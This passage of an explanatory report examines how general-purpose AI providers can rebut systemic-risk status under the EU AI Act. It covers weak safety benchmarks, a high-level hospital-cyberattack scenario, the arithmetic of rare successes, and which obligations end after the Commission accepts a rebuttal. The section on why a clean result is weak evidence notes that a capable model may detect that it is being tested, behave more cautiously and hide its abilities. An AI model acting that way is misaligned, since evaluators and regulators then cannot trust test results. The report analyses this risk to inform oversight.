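Many safety benchmarks are flawed evidence for a similar reason. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests how well a model resists prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal content across 12 kinds of hazard. According to Vanschoren, many models fail more than 10% of the time. But even a perfect result would mainly show that the model refuses well, which does not help the provider under paragraph 40.

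Hacker and colleagues explain that the Code also requires companies to look beyond the four named risks for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They criticise the Code for leaving discrimination and false information off its list. A provider would have to cover these briefly, but could argue that they are no worse in its model than in weaker ones and so are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

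### Cyber offence, from scenario to remaining doubt

A rebuttal on this ground would have to link each test to a way the model might cause harm. The hypothetical case below uses cyber offence because tests for it are more mature than those for manipulation or loss of control.

In this scenario, a criminal group wants to shut down dozens of hospitals by attacking a company that supplies software to all of them. The group has some technical skill but no expert who can find unknown software flaws.

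The model would have to find a flaw in the supplier's software, write a program that exploits it, and move through the supplier's network unnoticed. It would also have to recover from mistakes during a long attack. A model that can only find the flaw still helps, because the group could hire someone for the rest.

The provider tests its model and several weaker ones on the same set of hacking exercises. The exercises cover some of the skills the group needs, but a score on them does not show whether a model could carry out the whole attack.

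Suppose the provider's model solves 1% of the exercises, while one of the weaker models solves 80%. Taken at face value, this result would mean that one of the strongest models in the world is harmless in this respect.

The low hacking score remains open to doubt, because a model that strong is unlikely to be so much worse at hacking than a weaker one. If the test records show that it declined most of the exercises, the score is evidence of mitigation, not of a missing capability.

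To turn such a result into useful evidence, a provider would have to repeat the test on a version of the model without refusals, give that version the tools and time that real attackers would have, and run weaker models under the same conditions. The provider would then need an exercise that covers the whole attack. A frontier model that is also one of the best at programming would probably do well, and the rebuttal would fail.

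### A proposal to combine capability and safety tests

Vanschoren argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. He therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" system, in which a model's status would depend on both its general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks. To limit the cost, he would test models in two tiers:

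1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as conversations with simulated users. A model that stays below a set capability level and raises no red flags normally needs no further tests.
2. Models above that level take more demanding tests for specific dangers. So do models intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, however capable they are.

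A group of experts from several fields would set the thresholds. Vanschoren suggests reviewing the tests every six months, because fixed benchmarks go out of date as models improve.

Vanschoren's proposal doesn't make clear what happens to a very capable model that passes every safety test. He proposes classifying models on a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies. If both are necessary, the model would escape systemic-risk status, and his system would give this kind of rebuttal a proper procedure. If either is enough, the safety tests could only add models to the category. Most of his argument concerns dangerous models that capability tests miss, which suggests he means that either is enough.

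The first version would also be hard to reconcile with the current Act, because high-impact capabilities are enough for classification under Article 51(1)(a). The second would fit better, because the Commission can already designate less capable models using the Annex XIII criteria, which include benchmarks.

Vanschoren cites a survey that found 144 safety evaluations, many of them very narrow, and warns that questions written by AI models can be unreliable. There are no common standards for these tests, and he thinks a single score can't establish a model's full risk profile. A provider can use his list of methods to decide what to file, but no test has an agreed pass mark.

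### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A successful attack in a test proves that a model can carry it out, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough or often enough.

The arithmetic of rare successes illustrates this. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.5% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing no successes, and might then report that the model can't do the task. A criminal who ran the same model 1,000 times would expect about five successes. To reduce the chance of missing the danger to 5%, the tester would need about 600 attempts.

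More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently in tests. A capable model may notice signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and act more cautiously than it would in real use. It might also hide what it can do. Strong models are presumably better than weak ones at noticing such signs, so a provider that concedes its model has frontier capabilities makes its clean test results less convincing.

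Testing time is another limit. The AI Office is planning a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts how long such evaluations should last and whether they should be continuous. The Office's interest in them suggests it may not be satisfied with a few weeks of testing from outside.

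The Act's timetable makes such a rebuttal much harder, because a provider usually has to file before the main training run, when it has no model on which to carry out the risk assessment it needs. It can forecast benchmark scores, but there is no established way to forecast that a future model will not be dangerous. The provider could describe its plans for filtering the data, which it has to settle before training, and support them with experiments on small models. The Commission would then have to assume that the same method works at hundreds or thousands of times the scale.

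Changes after release can also make a sound assessment out of date. A customer may connect the model to a search engine, a laboratory robot or a set of hacking tools that didn't exist when the provider tested it. Further training can restore abilities that a filter kept out, and O'Brien and colleagues' experience with Wikipedia text shows that even harmless training can remove a safeguard by accident. A provider that keeps its model on its own servers can control who trains it further and watch for misuse. But under paragraph 40 the Commission would treat those controls as mitigations, so they could not support the rebuttal.

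## After acceptance: which obligations end and which remain

If the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider no longer has the extra duties that come with systemic-risk status, but it keeps the basic duties that apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The following hypothetical case includes all the dates because they matter.

A Canadian company plans a free open-weight model. It is dense, with 120 billion parameters, and the company will train it on 20 trillion tokens:

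6 × (120 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The company forecasts that its model will score about 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best model scores 173, and files a rebuttal on the capability ground. It has also signed the Code of Practice.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company settles its training plan | It has two weeks to notify the Commission |
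| 22 January | It notifies and attaches its rebuttal | Under the Code, it has until 19 February to approve a risk framework |
| 5 April | Training passes 10^25 FLOP | The systemic-risk duties begin |
| 1 June | It publishes the weights | It must have a representative in the EU and a report for the AI Office |
| 14 September | The Commission adopts an acceptance decision | None yet |
| 17 September | The company receives the decision | The systemic-risk duties end |
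| 6 March 2028 | It plans a large round of further training | It has to notify the Commission again |

### When the duties end

Under paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines, the company's systemic-risk duties end "from the moment when it is informed of the acceptance decision", which is 17 September, not 14 September. The duties applied for the 165 days before that, and acceptance does not cancel them retroactively, so the Commission could still fine the company if it skipped its safety tests in May.

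A court would probably agree with the Commission that the company's obligations applied until the rebuttal was accepted. The law presumed that the model had high-impact capabilities until the Commission decided otherwise, and if acceptance applied retroactively, every provider that hoped its rebuttal would succeed would be tempted to ignore its duties while it waited. The company could reasonably argue that the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), since the Commission has now agreed that it lacks those capabilities, and Article 52(2) doesn't specify when an accepted rebuttal takes effect.

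To spare the company these duties altogether, the Commission would have had to decide before 5 April, within 73 days of the notification.

| Duty | Until 17 September 2027 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and adversarial testing (Article 55) | Applies | Ends |
| Assessing and mitigating systemic risks (Article 55) | Applies | Ends |
| Reporting serious incidents (Article 55) | Applies | Ends |
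| Cybersecurity (Article 55) | Applies | Ends |
| Extra documentation on testing (Annex XI, Section 2) | Applies | Ends |
| Safety and Security chapter of the Code | Applies to signatories | Voluntary |
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | Applies | Remains, unless the model is open source |
| Information for companies building on the model (Article 53) | Applies | Remains, unless the model is open source |
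| Copyright policy and training-data summary (Article 53) | Applies | Remains |
| Authorised representative in the EU (Article 54) | Applies | Remains, unless the model is open source |
| Notifying the Commission again if the facts change | Does not apply | New duty |

### What the ended duties involve

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the short list of obligations in Article 55 into ten commitments. A company that hasn't signed the Code can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects it to explain how, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code.

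The company evaluates the model with quick tests at points fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute, and with a full assessment before release. The full assessment can include sets of questions, practical tasks, trials of how much the model helps people, and adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

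**Risk assessment and mitigation.** For each systemic risk, the company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It estimates the probability and severity of harm, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Its safeguards must suit how it releases the model and withstand attempts to remove them. This is particularly hard with an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it.

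The company puts the results in a Model Report, which it normally sends to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail.

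**Incident reporting.** The deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and it runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

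The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days after that. Suppose the Canadian company learns on 6 September that criminals used its model in a serious breach. It has to file a first report by 11 September. If it files that day, its next report is due by 9 October, after the acceptance decision. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, it no longer has to file that second report, though a sensible company would still send it.

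The cybersecurity commitment requires a company to decide which attackers it must keep out and to protect the model's weights against them. Acceptance spares the invented company almost none of this work. The commitment ends once the weights are public, and this model was exempt anyway because the downloadable Kimi K3 is much more capable.

**Responsibility within the company.** Someone on the executive board should monitor systemic risk without also running research or product development, and a board committee should oversee the work. A small company can instead assign oversight to one board member. The European Commission's legal study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on how companies should divide these roles, because clarification is most needed there, and provides a checklist.

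*Annex XI* (2024) requires extra documentation describing in detail how the company evaluated the model, including its criteria, metrics and results. Where applicable, the company must also describe its adversarial testing and fine-tuning. The copy on the website of DATUREX, a data-protection firm in Dresden, also includes an item on the architecture of the system around the model.

Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that assessing and mitigating systemic risk takes a "significant investment of time and resources", and they recommend that companies share test methods and infrastructure. Much of the cost is presumably fixed, since a company needs a framework, a risk officer and a process for incidents whether it has one large model or ten. A company with a single model above the threshold therefore saves the most from acceptance. A company that also has a frontier model must keep the whole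 programme running for it.

By September 2027, the hypothetical company has already completed its framework, full assessment and first Model Report. Acceptance ends only the recurring work, such as monitoring the model's use, reviewing the framework every year and updating the report.

A company that signed the Code remains a signatory after acceptance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Safety and Security chapter helps companies comply with Article 55, while the transparency and copyright chapters help them comply with Article 53. The company can follow the safety chapter voluntarily, or drop it and keep the other two. Companies can sign chapters separately, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

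The company should also keep its old records. The Commission can still ask how the company behaved between April and September, and a later reversal of the acceptance would bring all the duties back.

### What remains

The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four basic duties:

- **Technical documentation.** The company records how it designed, trained and tested the model, including the data, compute and energy it used. It gives this to the AI Office on request.
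- **Information for other companies.** Companies that build the model into their own products must be able to understand its abilities and limits well enough to meet their own duties under the Act.
- **A copyright policy.** Authors and publishers can reserve their rights against automated copying for data analysis. The company needs a method for detecting and respecting those reservations.
- **A public summary of the training data.** It has to follow the AI Office's template.

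The company must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU needs an authorised representative in the EU before it places its model on the market. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

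### The further gain for open-source models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source models from three of these duties: keeping technical documentation, providing information to other companies, and appointing a representative. Models with systemic risk can't use the exemptions, so acceptance ends these three duties for providers of open-source models but not for providers of closed ones. In this example, the Canadian company needed a representative from 1 June but can end the arrangement after 17 September if its model qualifies as open source.

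Downloadable weights are not enough for that. The European Commission requires three things:

1. **A free licence.** Anyone must be able to obtain, use, change and pass on the model. A licence fails this test if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. The company can require users to credit it or to share modified versions on the same terms.
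2. **No payment for the model.** The company can't charge businesses while letting academics use the model for free, or offer it only on its own website with a fee or advertising. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the data serve only the model's security. Optional paid support and premium versions are fine.
3. **Public information.** The company must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use. The instructions have to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limits, and what someone needs to build it into a product.

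Llama 3.1 405B would probably fail the first condition even if Meta rebutted the presumption, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. That requirement closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying term.

The Commission's guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. Paragraph 80 allows only limits on use that concern credit and licence terms, but paragraph 84 also allows specific limits on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, provided the limits are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A narrow ban on weapons development would probably be allowed, but a long list of forbidden topics might not.

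Providers of fully open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

### Why acceptance is provisional

Under an acceptance decision, the provider must notify the Commission again if any fact on which the Commission relied changes substantially, or if the provider knows that such a change is coming. It must also do so if it learns that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. In each case, the provider must supply all relevant information, and the Commission may change its acceptance to a rejection.

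The guidelines do not define "substantial". For a rebuttal based on weak capabilities, the relevant facts are mainly the model's compute, training methods and test scores, and any tools the provider expected it to use. For a rebuttal based on filtered training data, the relevant facts would include how hard it is to restore the missing knowledge. If outside researchers restored that knowledge in an afternoon, the provider would have to tell the Commission, even though it had not changed the model.

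The Commission could also leave the acceptance decision in place and later designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria, for instance if the model became extremely popular.

The decision would become unnecessary if the Commission raised the 10^25 threshold above the model's training compute. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review".

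### A large round of further training

In March 2028, the Canadian company decides to train its model to reason at length before it answers. It plans to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP and expects the model's score to rise by 15 points.

| | January 2027 filing | March 2028 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Expected score | 140 | 155 |
| Best model's score | 173 | About 189, if the frontier rises by 14 points a year |
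| Distance from the best model | 33 | About 34 |

The company should notify the Commission, even though the model would be no closer to the frontier than before. The duty depends on whether the facts have changed substantially, not on whether the Commission would reach a different result. Compute would rise by about a fifth, the expected score would be much higher, and the training method would be new. The Commission would have good reason to leave its acceptance in place. But if the company expected a score of 180, the model would be less than a year behind the best one, and the Commission would probably reverse its decision.

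The company should notify as soon as it has settled the plan, not after training. The guidelines set no deadline for this, but the two weeks that apply to a first notification are a sensible guide and would make the deadline 20 March.

The company can't rely on the one-third rule for modified models, even though the planned training uses only about 21% of the original compute. That rule applies to other companies, and the retrained model is still the one covered by the acceptance decision.

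The acceptance presumably stays in force while the Commission considers the new information, since nothing in the guidelines suspends it. The company is therefore better off than after its first filing, when it had to meet the systemic-risk duties while it waited. It should still keep the new weights private until the Commission answers, because if the Commission reversed its decision after the release, the company would have to manage the risks of a model it could no longer withdraw from people's computers.

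Under the guidelines, a model "becomes" one with systemic risk after a reversal, which suggests that the duties start with the new decision. A company that misled the Commission shouldn't count on this, because under general EU law an institution can retroactively withdraw a decision obtained with false information. A reversal would also end the open-source exemptions, so a careful company would keep its technical documentation up to date even while it doesn't have to.

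### Powers that survive acceptance

The Commission keeps its powers to request information under Article 91, to evaluate models under Article 92 and to request measures under Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level
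- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

Article 93(1) covers providers in general, so the first and third powers clearly apply to a model after acceptance. The second is harder to apply, because the Commission would be asking the provider to reduce a systemic risk after deciding that there was none. The Commission would more likely first reverse the acceptance or designate the model as having systemic risk. Article 93(3), which lets the Commission make a provider's commitments to reduce risk binding, mentions only providers of models with systemic risk.

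A recall of an open-weight model can't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so these powers are best used before the company releases a new version.

### What the public loses

The most serious loss is probably incident reporting. Until 17 September 2027, the company has to look for signs that its model contributed to a death or a major cyberattack and report them within days. After that date, it no longer has to do either. Article 73 also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but it covers only those systems, and the postponed high-risk rules won't yet apply in September 2027.

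The public also gets no further summaries of the company's risk assessments. The AI Office no longer receives updated Model Reports, which include what the company plans to build next.

Losing free access for evaluators matters less for an open model, since researchers can download the weights and run any test they like. They lose access only to versions that the company keeps private, such as those with fewer safeguards. If the model is closed, outside evaluators may lose their only way to examine it closely.

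Once the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the company no longer has to produce incident reports and risk assessments. This loss is modest if the decision was right, because stronger models are available and their providers still have the full duties. But if the decision was wrong, the mistake is harder to discover without the documents that would reveal it.

### What companies building on the model should know

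A hospital supplier that builds a product on the Canadian model might not learn that the model's status has changed, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its decision. The supplier should ask, and could insist on a contract term requiring the company to report any change in either direction. It should also have a second model ready in case the Commission restricts the first.

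Acceptance on the capability ground means only that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. It does not show whether the model gives reliable medical advice, and acceptance on any ground does not certify that a model is safe.

The open-source exemption can also leave the supplier with less information. Before acceptance, the company had to give the supplier the documentation it needed to meet its own duties. Afterwards, the company may publish only the basic instructions that the exemption requires, so the supplier should save the fuller documents while they are available.

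A downstream provider that thinks the model's provider is breaking the rules can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a form that can be submitted in any official EU language. The complaint must give reasons and can't be anonymous. It can concern any infringement of Articles 53 to 55, but fewer of those duties apply after acceptance, and for an open-source model the remaining ones are mainly the two on copyright and training data.

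The acceptance decision doesn't cover a retrained version of the model if the retraining is heavy enough to make another company its provider. Under the one-third rule, this happens when the retraining uses more than 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6.7 trillion tokens. Including the original training, the total would be at least 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new provider would have to notify the Commission and file its own rebuttal.

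Acceptance can make the rules stricter for a company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute. Once the model loses systemic-risk status, the fixed threshold for such a company drops from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^22, which it can reach by training on about 46 billion tokens. The Canadian company can prevent this for its users by publishing how much compute it used.
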